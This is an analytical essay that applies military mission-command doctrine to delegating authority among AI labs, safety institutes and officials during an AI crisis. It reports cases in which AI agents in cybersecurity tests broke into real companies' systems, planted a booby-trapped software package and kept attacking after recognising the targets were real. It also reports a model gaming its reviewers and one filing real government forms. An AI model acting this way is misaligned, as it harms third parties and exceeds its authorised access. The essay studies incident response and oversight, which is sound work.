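# Trust, shared understanding and competence as conditions for delegating authority in an AI crisis

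## What delegated initiative is and who would use it in an AI crisis

Delegated initiative means acting on one's own judgement, without asking first, to achieve an aim that a superior has set. It is the basis of mission command, a way of running military operations in which a superior states the aim and subordinates decide how to reach it. American, British and NATO doctrine all endorse mission command, provided that subordinates are competent, superiors and subordinates trust each other, and everyone involved understands the situation and the aim in much the same way.

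An AI crisis is a fast-moving event in which an advanced AI system threatens serious public harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Such an event could start at night or over a weekend, and the people who notice it first may not have the authority to respond. They would have to choose between acting and waiting for someone senior, which is the choice mission command addresses. But they would be working in companies and government offices, where nobody can take for granted the trust, shared understanding and competence that mission command relies on in the military.

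### Why armies delegate

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) is the fullest American statement of the case for delegated initiative. It starts from the view that war is chaotic and that most plans must change once fighting begins. No single person knows enough to make every important decision, or could keep up with the number of decisions combat demands. The officer on the spot often has a better view and can respond to a threat or an opportunity before it passes.

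The idea goes back to the Prussian reforms that followed Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, warned that commanders who keep intervening in person take over others' work and end up with more tasks than they can finish. The German army wrote the approach, which it called *Auftragstaktik*, into its regulations in 1888.

An overloaded commander can also add a layer of officers in between. The U.S. Marine Corps' 1996 manual *Command and Control* explains why this helps only up to a point. As a rule of thumb, one person can effectively command between three and seven subordinates, and fewer when the situation changes quickly. The Marines entered the Second World War with nine-man rifle squads, whose leaders often could not direct all eight others in combat. They solved this problem by creating four-man fire teams within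 the squad. But every added layer slows the flow of information up and down. An organisation that sends all its decisions upwards therefore tends either to overload the person at the top or to slow down.

Referral delay is the time lost while a decision goes up to a higher authority and comes back. Delegation shortens this delay and eases the load on commanders, who can generally handle more subordinates if they leave the details to them. The Army still limits delegation. Commanders keep some decisions for themselves and loosen or tighten control as the situation requires. They can delegate authority but not responsibility, so they still answer for what their subordinates do.

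### Intent and the seven principles

Subordinates' initiative needs limits, and the commander's intent sets them. The U.S. Army, following joint American doctrine, defines intent as a clear and concise statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meaning the conditions that should exist when the operation ends. Intent also allows subordinates to pursue the commander's aim without further orders after the plan has broken down. The Army wants commanders to write it themselves, in a brief paragraph plain enough for soldiers two levels down to remember.

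The manual gives an example from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant instructed William T. Sherman to break up Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army, push as far as possible into the enemy's country and damage its war resources. Grant left Sherman free to carry out the work in his own way, but asked to see a plan. Sherman's reply, dated six days later, set out the plan and showed that he understood his part in the larger campaign. He would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant.

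The Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The first three describe people and the relations between them, and the other four concern what people order and do. Commanders state their intent and issue mission orders, which set out the results to achieve and leave the method open. Subordinates use disciplined initiative when existing orders no longer make sense and they act to serve the intent instead. Commanders accept the risk of letting them do so.

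A superior who wants to borrow the method can draft a mission order in an afternoon, but nobody can create trust or a shared view of the situation by order. The Army warns that both take time to develop.

Stenson and Crisco (2019), in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, presented the 2019 edition as a clarification, because soldiers had been using "mission command" for a philosophy, a staff function and a set of computer systems. That edition still appears to be in force. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, quote it as current, and Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026), in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles*, still work from its seven principles. The *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft list from the Army's headquarters for Europe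 and Africa (USAREUR-AF), records newer editions of four other manuals but keeps the 2019 date for this one.

Other forces name nearly the same conditions. The foreword to the British Centre for Army Leadership's *Mission Command and Leadership on Operations Since 1991* includes trust and mutual understanding among the British Army's principles, and a British summary of NATO doctrine, *Key updates in AJP-01, Allied Joint Doctrine, Edition F Version 1*, adds clear communication to those two. Neither document names competence. The U.S. Marine Corps comes close by advising commanders to delegate more to subordinates who are experienced, motivated and willing to accept responsibility. The omission probably reflects an assumption more than a disagreement, since an army that trains its own officers for years can perhaps take their competence for granted.

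Doctrine of this sort is guidance on how to command, not proof that commanding this way works, and its authors chose the historical examples in it. The US Army has also had trouble following its own advice. Doug Orsi and Bobby Mundell, two retired colonels writing in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, analysed 52 student research projects on mission command soon after the 2019 edition came out. The students identified excessive bureaucracy at home bases as one obstacle. Orsi and Mundell traced the problem to leaders who avoid risk and do not trust their subordinates, and doubted that a new manual would fix it.

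### Who could act in an AI crisis

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A lab runs its models on computers that it owns or rents, so its staff can halt an agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision), cut its connection to the internet, or withdraw a model from every customer at once. This control does not extend beyond the lab's own systems. If an agent has left a program running on another company's machines, the lab's engineers would commit a crime under both American and British law if they logged in without authorisation to remove it. A lab also cannot recall a model once outsiders have downloaded it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), points out that people can use and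 modify openly released models with little oversight.

Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has CAISSI, formerly CAISI and before that the US AI Safety Institute. Their governments founded them to do research and testing, not to regulate. In an emergency they can contribute knowledge, since an evaluator who has spent weeks probing a model can tell a lab or a minister how alarming a particular behaviour is. An institute cannot itself turn off a company's model, and its access to models and records has depended largely on the companies' cooperation.

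Government officials, from ministers to the night staff of a cybersecurity agency, get their powers from law, and those powers vary by country and office. A duty official can usually call a company, warn likely victims and wake a minister, but forcing a company to do something generally requires a specific legal power, which may belong to someone more senior or to a court.

How far up a decision would have to go depends on how drastic it is. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes three classes of measures for containing AI systems that have slipped out of human control:

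- Class 0 includes closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and automatic kill switches.
- Class 1 includes shutting down or dividing up networks and denying access to computing power.
- Class 2 includes switching off critical infrastructure such as electricity, and accepting catastrophic side effects in order to prevent something worse.

A lab could carry out much of Class 0 on its own premises. Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare authorisation at the national security level for the escalating measures needed against a hostile AI system. The scheme is a proposal and gives nobody new powers.

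It is also unclear when a company's problem becomes a public emergency. Somani and colleagues found in July 2025 that no clear thresholds existed for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Their recommendations follow the division of powers fairly closely. They ask developers to write and rehearse escalation procedures and prepare containment measures, governments to consider compulsory reporting, and the institutes to help coordinate across sectors and borders.

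### Three organisations without a common commander

The U.S. Marine Corps defines a chain of command as an unbroken line of authority and responsibility from one commander to the next. Each mission has a single commander, and each commander takes orders for that mission from only one superior. Labs, institutes and governments do not form a single chain of command. A duty manager at a lab answers to the lab's executives, an evaluator to the institute's director, and an official to a minister or an agency head. Institutes and officials may serve the same government, but the lab is outside that hierarchy.

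"Delegation" therefore has its military sense inside each organisation, where a superior can tell a subordinate in advance what to decide alone. The term mostly does not have that sense between a government and a lab, because the lab already controls its own systems and needs nobody's permission to turn off its own agent. A government can restrict that control or impose duties on the lab by law, and a lab can grant an institute access by agreement.

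In an army, each commander's intent fits within that of the commanders above, so two units that have lost contact can still work towards one purpose. A lab and a government have no shared commander who could write a statement of intent for both to follow. The lab's executives might put their customers' safety first, while a minister might put national infrastructure first.

In its doctrine, the U.S. Army counts government agencies, non-governmental organisations and parts of the private sector among its "unified action partners", with whom soldiers plan and coordinate. It calls shared understanding with these partners a critical challenge. This relationship is a closer model for an AI crisis than the one between a general and a colonel, but it is a weaker basis for delegating authority because partners can decline to cooperate.

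### A case at 2 a.m.

In a hypothetical case, the duty manager at a frontier lab receives an alert at 2 a.m. on a Saturday that one of the lab's agents appears to be active on the computers of an outside company that has no dealings with the lab. The evidence is strong but could be wrong. A customer may have deliberately directed the agent at the company, the agent may have reached those computers by mistake during an ordinary task, or it may be working against the people responsible for it. Three people must make decisions that night, and each needs about an hour to reach a superior.

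Gruetzemacher reserves the term "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. At 2 a.m. nobody can tell whether this incident is one of them, and a single command might end it. Gruetzemacher also recommends automatic cut-outs for accidents and deliberate escalation for hostile systems, but the duty manager does not know which of the two this is.

The duty manager can stop the one agent in under a minute. Stopping every agent that runs on the same model would guard against the same fault elsewhere, but it would interrupt the work of thousands of customers. Letting the agent run a little longer might reveal what it is doing, but would expose the outside company to further harm. The manager must also decide whether to tell the company and the institute before the lab's lawyers have seen the facts.

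The evaluator on call at the safety institute has tested this model, but knows about the night's events only from the duty manager. The lab will want to know how serious the behaviour looks, and the evaluator will have to answer from partial evidence. The evaluator must then decide whether to alert the government, which would mean repeating information the lab gave in confidence.

The government official hears about the incident second-hand from the evaluator. The official can warn the outside company, alert other organisations that might be at risk, and press the lab to withdraw the model, but cannot force it to do so that night. A late warning leaves the company exposed, but a false alarm could make labs slower to call the next time.

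Suppose each of the three consults a superior before making the next call. The duty manager rings the institute at 3 a.m., the evaluator rings the official at 4, and the official warns the outside company at 5. If all three act on their own judgement and spend ten minutes each, the warning arrives at 2.30, two and a half hours earlier. The duty manager could also ring the company directly at 2.05, if the lab's rules allow it or the manager thinks the executives would want it.

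## What competence to judge means

In the 2 a.m. case, three people who act on their own judgement get the warning out two and a half hours sooner, but the speed helps only if they decide well. The U.S. Army calls competent commanders, subordinates and teams the basis of mission command. Its soldiers become competent through training, education, successive postings and their own study. Commanders keep assessing their subordinates' competence and use these assessments to judge how far to trust each one to carry out a mission order alone. They should delegate authority in proportion to that trust, so an experienced captain may get more freedom than a new lieutenant with the same orders.

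The main passage on competence in the U.S. Army's manual describes people who can perform assigned tasks to standard. That ability is not enough for delegated initiative, which begins where the assigned task no longer fits the situation. Elsewhere in the manual, the Army wants commanders to give greater authority to subordinates who have shown technical competence and whose judgement they trust, and to train them to use good judgement when they act on their own initiative.

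### Task skill, judgement and the wider aim

"Competence" can cover three abilities. Task skill is the ability to do a known job to a known standard. Judgement is the ability to understand a situation nobody foresaw and find a workable response. Grasp of the wider aim means knowing what one's superiors want to achieve, and why, well enough to tell whether the response would help. Competence to judge requires both judgement and a grasp of the aim. Task skill usually contributes to it, but a person can be very skilled at a task and have little competence to judge.

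Before subordinates act on their own initiative, the U.S. Army expects them to consider whether the action would further their commander's intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting the coordination of the rest of the operation.

One of the manual's historical examples shows how judgement differs from task skill. In June 1966, near Dak To in Vietnam, a force that the Americans took for a North Vietnamese battalion surrounded Captain William Carpenter's company. Calling in an air strike is a set task, with standard techniques and safe distances. Carpenter knew these, but judged that a strike at a safe distance would not stop the attack. The only aircraft available carried napalm. He told the air controller to aim at the smoke marking his own position, reasoning that the napalm would splash forward onto the attackers. It did, and the company survived. The Army chose this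 example knowing how it ended. If the napalm had fallen short, the same reasoning might now be cited as a warning against recklessness.

The duty manager in the 2 a.m. case has the task skill, since stopping an agent takes a single command. Suppose the lab's customers include hospitals that use its agents to assign beds and order drugs, and a foreign government that uses them to run its tax office. If the manager stops every agent that runs on the model, the hospitals may have to go back to paper, and the foreign government may interpret the loss of service as political pressure from the lab's home country. An engineer can know how to stop the system and still have no basis for weighing either consequence.

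The other two people have different gaps in their knowledge. The evaluator may be expert at measuring a model's behaviour in a test but unsure what the same behaviour means on a stranger's network. The official may understand the national interest well but not know what would break if the lab withdrew the model.

### When quick judgement deserves confidence

All three have to decide quickly. The U.S. Army accepts that commanders who are short of time will rely on intuition, which it describes as recognising patterns rather than comparing options. It adds that this takes enough experience and that sound intuition differs from uninformed assumption, but its manual gives little help in telling the two apart.

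Two psychologists from opposing schools worked on that problem together. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, and Gary Klein had studied experts who decide well under pressure. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), reported that they had expected to disagree and mostly did not. They adopted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition: something in the situation acts as a cue, the cue brings stored information to mind, and that information supplies the answer. From this they drew two conditions for skilled intuition:

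- The environment must be regular enough. There must be stable relationships between cues that someone could in principle identify and what happens next, or between those cues and the results of possible actions.
- The person must have had an adequate chance to learn those relationships, through long practice with feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, because good moves in both improve the odds without guaranteeing success. This gives some support to the Army's trust in the intuition of experienced officers, although Kahneman and Klein mention warfare only in passing.

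Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. In research that Kahneman and Klein describe, these nurses could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how, but when researchers questioned them closely about particular cases, they identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

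Experts do poorly at long-range political forecasting. Philip Tetlock studied specialists' forecasts of strategic and economic events for some fifteen years and found that the specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment rather than the forecasters, because they think large historical developments are too complex for anyone to predict. They also cite a review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among test pilots, accountants and chess masters, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts.

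Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm among professionals. If they are right, "Is this person competent?" is too broad a question for anyone deciding what to delegate.

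Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, infecting them and making his predictions come true. A lab could have a milder version of this problem. If its staff stop every agent that looks suspicious, they seldom learn what those agents would have done, and may never get better at recognizing danger.

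Confidence is a poor guide to whether people are right. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt certain after learning this. A superior deciding whom to trust should therefore ignore how confident a subordinate sounds. Kahneman and Klein recommend asking how predictable the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn it.

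### How experienced fire commanders decide

Klein's side of the argument rests largely on research with firefighters. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), a study for the US Army's behavioural research institute, reports interviews with 26 fire officers who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described at least one demanding incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and looked for decision points, where the officer could have acted differently. They found 156 across 32 incidents.

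At 127 of the 156 decision points, or 81 percent, the officer recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew at once what to do. Officers compared two or more options in less than 12 percent of cases. Klein and colleagues had expected officers to weigh two options at a time, but the officers usually considered only one. An officer who had doubts about an option imagined carrying it out, then either adjusted it or dropped it and tried the next.

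Klein and colleagues studied how the officers made decisions but not whether the decisions were correct, so the 81 percent figure does not measure how well the officers decided. The study relied on the officers' memories, in a few cases of events more than five years earlier, and did not formally check whether different coders would classify the same decision the same way.

One fire in the study was unlike anything the officers had seen. A tank ruptured at a rural oil pumping station in midwinter, with a wind chill of minus 40 degrees, and the burning oil sent up flames more than 50 feet high. Fire companies from six small towns took a week to contain it, and spent the third day doing nothing but planning. Officers used recognition at only 10 of 22 decision points (45 percent) in this fire, compared with 117 of 134 (87 percent) across the other incidents. Klein and colleagues wrote that the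 fire had in effect "reduced" the chiefs "to the level of novices".

The chiefs may have deliberated more for reasons besides the fire's novelty. They had no clear overall commander at first, made many decisions in groups, and often had hours to make them. But when the companies eventually brought in consultants who had handled fires of that size, the consultants looked at the same fire and saw immediately what to do, so experience probably explains much of the difference.

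In a later study, *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (1990), Taynor, Klein and Thordsen followed 17 senior commanders, with a median of 24 years' experience, through a group of forest fires that took some 4,000 people to fight. They sorted 110 decision points into two kinds. Functional decisions, such as where to dig a firebreak, mattered mainly within the commander's own area of responsibility. Organisational decisions, 28 percent of the total, required the commander to consider how other people would be affected and would react. The area commander, for instance, had to divide the region among several teams, knowing that the boundaries would change each fire's national priority and therefore its share of scarce crews.

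The commanders usually made functional decisions by recognition, but for most organisational ones they compared several options. Taynor and colleagues checked their coding on a sample of 18 decision points, and two independent coders agreed about nine times in ten. Comparing options takes longer, but it is not a worse way to decide and may well be a better one when the consequences are wide. Even people with decades of practice seldom had a ready answer when a decision affected other people's work, as the duty manager's would if it meant stopping every agent.

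### Whether experience is enough in a new kind of crisis

These findings support an argument against assuming that experienced people will judge well in an AI crisis:

1. Fast judgement is reliable only where the situation offers regular cues and the person has learned them through practice with clear feedback.
2. An AI crisis of a kind that has never happened before offers few such cues, and nobody has had practice with it.
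3. Experience alone therefore does not show that a person's fast judgement will be sound in such a crisis.

The first premise restates Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. They drew these from earlier research, including their own, and ran no new experiment. The premise allows that a person may guess right by luck, but a superior cannot plan on that. It also applies only to fast judgement. Someone with an hour to compare options and consult others depends less on remembered patterns, but in the 2 a.m. case that hour is the delay that delegation is supposed to avoid.

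The second premise treats two kinds of difficulty as one. Long-range political forecasting may have no usable regularities, so practice would not help. Kahneman and Klein also mention firefighters facing a blaze in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its supports. That fire obeyed ordinary physics, but the firefighters had never had a chance to learn how such a building behaves. An AI crisis would probably involve both kinds of difficulty. An agent moving through a network leaves traces in the logs, and people could learn to read them. A foreign government's reaction to a sudden loss of service is much harder to learn to predict, because such events are rare and each has different causes.

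The premise is therefore stronger for the political and social side of a crisis than for the technical side, where it depends on how much relevant practice the staff of labs and institutes have had.

Experienced people may still judge well in an unprecedented crisis, and their superiors would not necessarily do better. A chief executive or minister has had no more practice with such a crisis than the duty manager. Referring the decision upwards can bring in legal authority, a better grasp of the wider aim and time to think, but it cannot supply experience that nobody has. This lack of experience is therefore a reason against deferring to seniority as well as against trusting the person on the spot.

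### Skills that carry over

One objection is that no crisis is entirely new. Someone always has to contain the damage, decide what to deal with first and tell the right people. People practise these jobs in fires, epidemics and ordinary cyberattacks, often with clear feedback. If the 2 a.m. incident consists mostly of such work, their skill should carry over even though nobody has seen an incident like it before.

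The firefighting research gives this objection some support. Even at the pumping station, officers handled 10 of the 22 decision points by recognition. Experienced people can also notice that a case is abnormal before they understand it. Klein and colleagues interviewed one officer who had led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire, with little effect. The house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. The researchers thought he had reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

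Another of their cases shows how a skill can carry over imperfectly. A commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. She was lying face down, so he rejected two standard harnesses, which fasten from the front. In less than a minute he thought of using a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder, because he could attach it from behind. But ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so the woman slipped through. A crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that a simple rope would have worked better.

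A skill can also mislead when the new situation only resembles the old one. Disconnecting an infected computer is usually right in an ordinary cyberattack, but if an AI agent has already copied itself elsewhere and responds to interference, disconnecting the computer could activate the copies. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals and the people watching them find it hard to see where real expertise ends. Klein was thinking of engineers and weather forecasters, who get clear feedback and typically decline to judge matters outside their field, while Kahneman was thinking of financial professionals and intelligence analysts, who get late and ambiguous feedback on their long-term mistakes. Kahneman and Klein agreed that experts can often tell when a situation is abnormal, but are much worse at telling which of their own intuitions rest on skill.

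The objection therefore succeeds for particular decisions, but it does not establish that a person is competent to handle the crisis as a whole. This suggests delegating one kind of decision at a time, which U.S. Army rules already allow. Commanders can delegate authority over a technical specialty or specific kinds of action, and can set a time limit on it.

In the 2 a.m. case, the lab's executives could reasonably let the duty manager stop a single agent and ring the affected company, because engineers can practise both and see the results. They would have much less reason to let the manager decide alone whether to stop every agent, since that decision involves hospitals and foreign governments, which the manager has had no chance to learn about. The manager would still need to notice when the familiar response had stopped working. For example, if the intrusion continued after the agent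 had stopped, the manager would be in much the same position as the officer whose water had no effect on the fire.

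## Whether labs, safety institutes and officials are competent to judge

By the autumn of 2026, at least two frontier labs had been through something close to the 2 a.m. case. During tests, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the computers of companies that had no part in the tests. The people who dealt with these intrusions now have some of the practice that quick judgement requires.

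To judge competently in an AI crisis, labs, safety institutes and officials would need technical knowledge of the models, experience of emergencies and a grasp of the public interest. The public interest matters because most of those at risk would be neither the lab's staff nor its customers. Each of the three groups has some of these abilities and lacks others.

### The labs

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's staff then searched their own records for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), they began with 141,006 test runs on 23 July and halted all cybersecurity tests that day. They found three intrusions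 the next day and told the affected organisations on 27 July. In August they found a fourth intrusion, which dated from January.

All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information. A partner company, Irregular, had built the exercises. Anthropic's staff believed the test machines were sealed off from the internet and told the models so in their instructions. But the two companies had misunderstood each other. The machines had internet access, and neither company noticed. The instructions also did not limit where a model could look for the hidden information.

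- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target but found a real company with a similar name. In four separate runs it attacked that company, and it got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning identified the company as real, but it carried on.
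- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems ran the package before PyPI removed it, within an hour. The model used passwords from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

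In its July report, Anthropic judged these events closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation. The lab was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped without prompting.

Anthropic withdrew much of this on 9 September, after its researchers reran the models from various points in the incidents and edited the evidence they saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic now attributed the incidents to two faults in the models as well as to the open connection: biased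 reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. The lab conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed.

The duty manager in the 2 a.m. case would have to decide whether the agent had made an honest mistake or disregarded signs that it should stop, the same question Anthropic's researchers misjudged in July. The researchers had complete transcripts and no attack in progress, yet they took about six weeks to change their minds. But their first decision, to halt every cybersecurity test, was right whether the fault lay in the set-up or in the models. A manager may likewise be able to stop an agent safely without knowing why it misbehaved, which is another reason to delegate the decision to stop it separately from the diagnosis.

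Anthropic's staff had read other warning signs well. In February they noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to game its scores, and discarded three days of training. In April the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Yet Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the lab had relied largely on a single layer of defence. Its human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. Kahneman and Klein would expect such uneven judgement from professionals.

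Confusion between tests and reality continued after the July discoveries. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of an American government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that 19 of the 20 dated from August, after Anthropic had published its first report.

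Anthropic has published far more about its mistakes than most companies would, so it would be unfair to conclude that its staff have worse judgment than those of other labs. In October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents.

There is less evidence about how well lab staff understand the public interest. One relevant case is Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 before its release. The first version's training included tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second version was trained without those tasks and scored slightly worse on tests of alignment (roughly, how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), though the difference was within the usual variation. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the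 lab released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake and thinks it probably made the model more prone to misbehave.

The lab had imperfect information, including weak signs that the tasks made models lazy. But its employees experienced usability every day, while the risk fell partly on strangers, such as the security company whose database Mythos 5 later entered. The incidents did not force the lab into a harder choice of this kind, such as whether to cut off a hospital. When staff halted the tests in July, they delayed their own work and their partners'.

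### The institutes

The American institute, CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), is part of the Commerce Department. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report published by ABC News.

If each employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for about 40 people and leave nothing for computing. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one specialist on shift at all times takes four or five people. Doing this for each of the five or so frontier labs would take up at least half the staff. Keeping people on call at home would require fewer, but they would still have to do their ordinary testing the next morning.

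CAISSI has also lacked steady leadership. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of CAISSI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has also served as acting director. An evaluator who wanted guidance at night would therefore be calling someone who also runs a much larger organisation.

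The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Not publishing could weaken its judgement over time, because evaluators need feedback to improve and outside researchers can't point out errors in work they haven't seen. But neither the small budget nor the lack of publications shows that the remaining evaluators are bad at their work.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology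 industry. Others argue that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money.

The second view has some merit on competence. The evaluator in the 2 a.m. case knew the model but had little idea what the government most wanted to protect, which people who work near decision-makers tend to learn. More money would also pay for more specialists. But working near decision-makers could also teach evaluators which findings are unwelcome and lead them to soften their warnings, which would make them no more useful than evaluators who miss the danger.

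Khan (2026) is more pessimistic about government testing in general. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Khan writes that evaluating a frontier model requires access to the model, up-to-date methods and the kind of talent that developers employ, and that the US government has none of these. The claim about access is too strong, because OpenAI and other developers have worked with CAISI on tests before release, although they did so voluntarily.

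Khan's point about methods is harder to answer. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control. If the duty manager asks how serious the agent's behaviour looks, an evaluator can compare it with behaviour seen in earlier tests but has no agreed scale for rating it. Two competent evaluators could disagree, with no quick way to settle it.

The comparison with CAISSI puts the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at roughly $80 million a year. Its evaluators have also worked with versions of models that ordinary customers cannot use. On 4 August 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so there was no misunderstanding about the connection. The larger budget evidently did not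 stop the test from going wrong, but the British evaluators are now among the few people outside the labs who have seen an agent exceed its limits on the live internet.

Labs can interrupt this kind of practice. After its July discoveries, Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models by outside testers. It resumed them once it had drawn up procedures for testers to follow, such as checking that a test environment is sealed and stating exactly which systems are off limits. The pause was prudent, but an institute that loses access for several weeks may be unfamiliar with the model it tests when it returns.

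### Government officials

In the United States, responsibility for AI moved towards the White House during the autumn. On 4 October, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force has 120 days to analyse and report on the risks and opportunities of AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so its report is due in about February 2027.

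Clayton was chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission when the stock market crashed in March 2020. Some of that experience should carry over to an AI crisis, such as deciding on incomplete information and keeping many firms and agencies informed. But financial regulators had studied market crashes for decades and had some tools, including automatic trading halts, that were better tested than anything AI officials have.

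The Force may be better placed to learn what the public wants protected. It plans to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A hospital or power company could tell the Force what would break if a lab withdrew a model, which the duty manager and the official in the 2 a.m. case do not know. This knowledge will help only if it reaches the people on night duty, and a report to the president could leave them no better prepared.

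The Force has also begun some practical work. Hoefer writes that at its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to work out how labs should alert federal officials to incidents. The next day, three agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Such procedures can make up for some inexperience if staff rehearse them.

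The evidence on federal AI staffing is patchy, and most of it is discouraging. In December 2025 the administration launched the U.S. Tech Force, a programme for recruiting technical staff. By June 2026 it had brought in only 10 people, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). That executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the government's personnel office 60 days to expand the programme's hiring of information security specialists. The programme was still new when the 10 hires were reported, so the number may have risen since, and the government also employs AI specialists outside it. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government needs to start rebuilding its expertise now.

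Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. This suggests that the post seldom turns non-specialists into AI specialists, but it does not indicate how well the officers judged while in office.

Officials know some things that labs do not. The government has classified intelligence, expertise in biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers. In the 2 a.m. case, an official might know that a foreign intelligence service had been trying to get into the same outside company for months, which would change the meaning of the alert. But Khan warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to apply this knowledge to AI models do not yet exist in usable form.

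Hardly anyone has tried to find out what security officials as a group understand about AI. The Institute for Security and Technology and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, surveyed national security practitioners about the implications of AI. Verman and Karlen (2026), in *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers*, describe the survey as the first of its kind. Even a good survey records what practitioners think about AI but not how they would decide in a crisis. To learn that, someone would have to put them through realistic exercises and compare their decisions with those of people who know the models well.

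### How fast experience goes out of date

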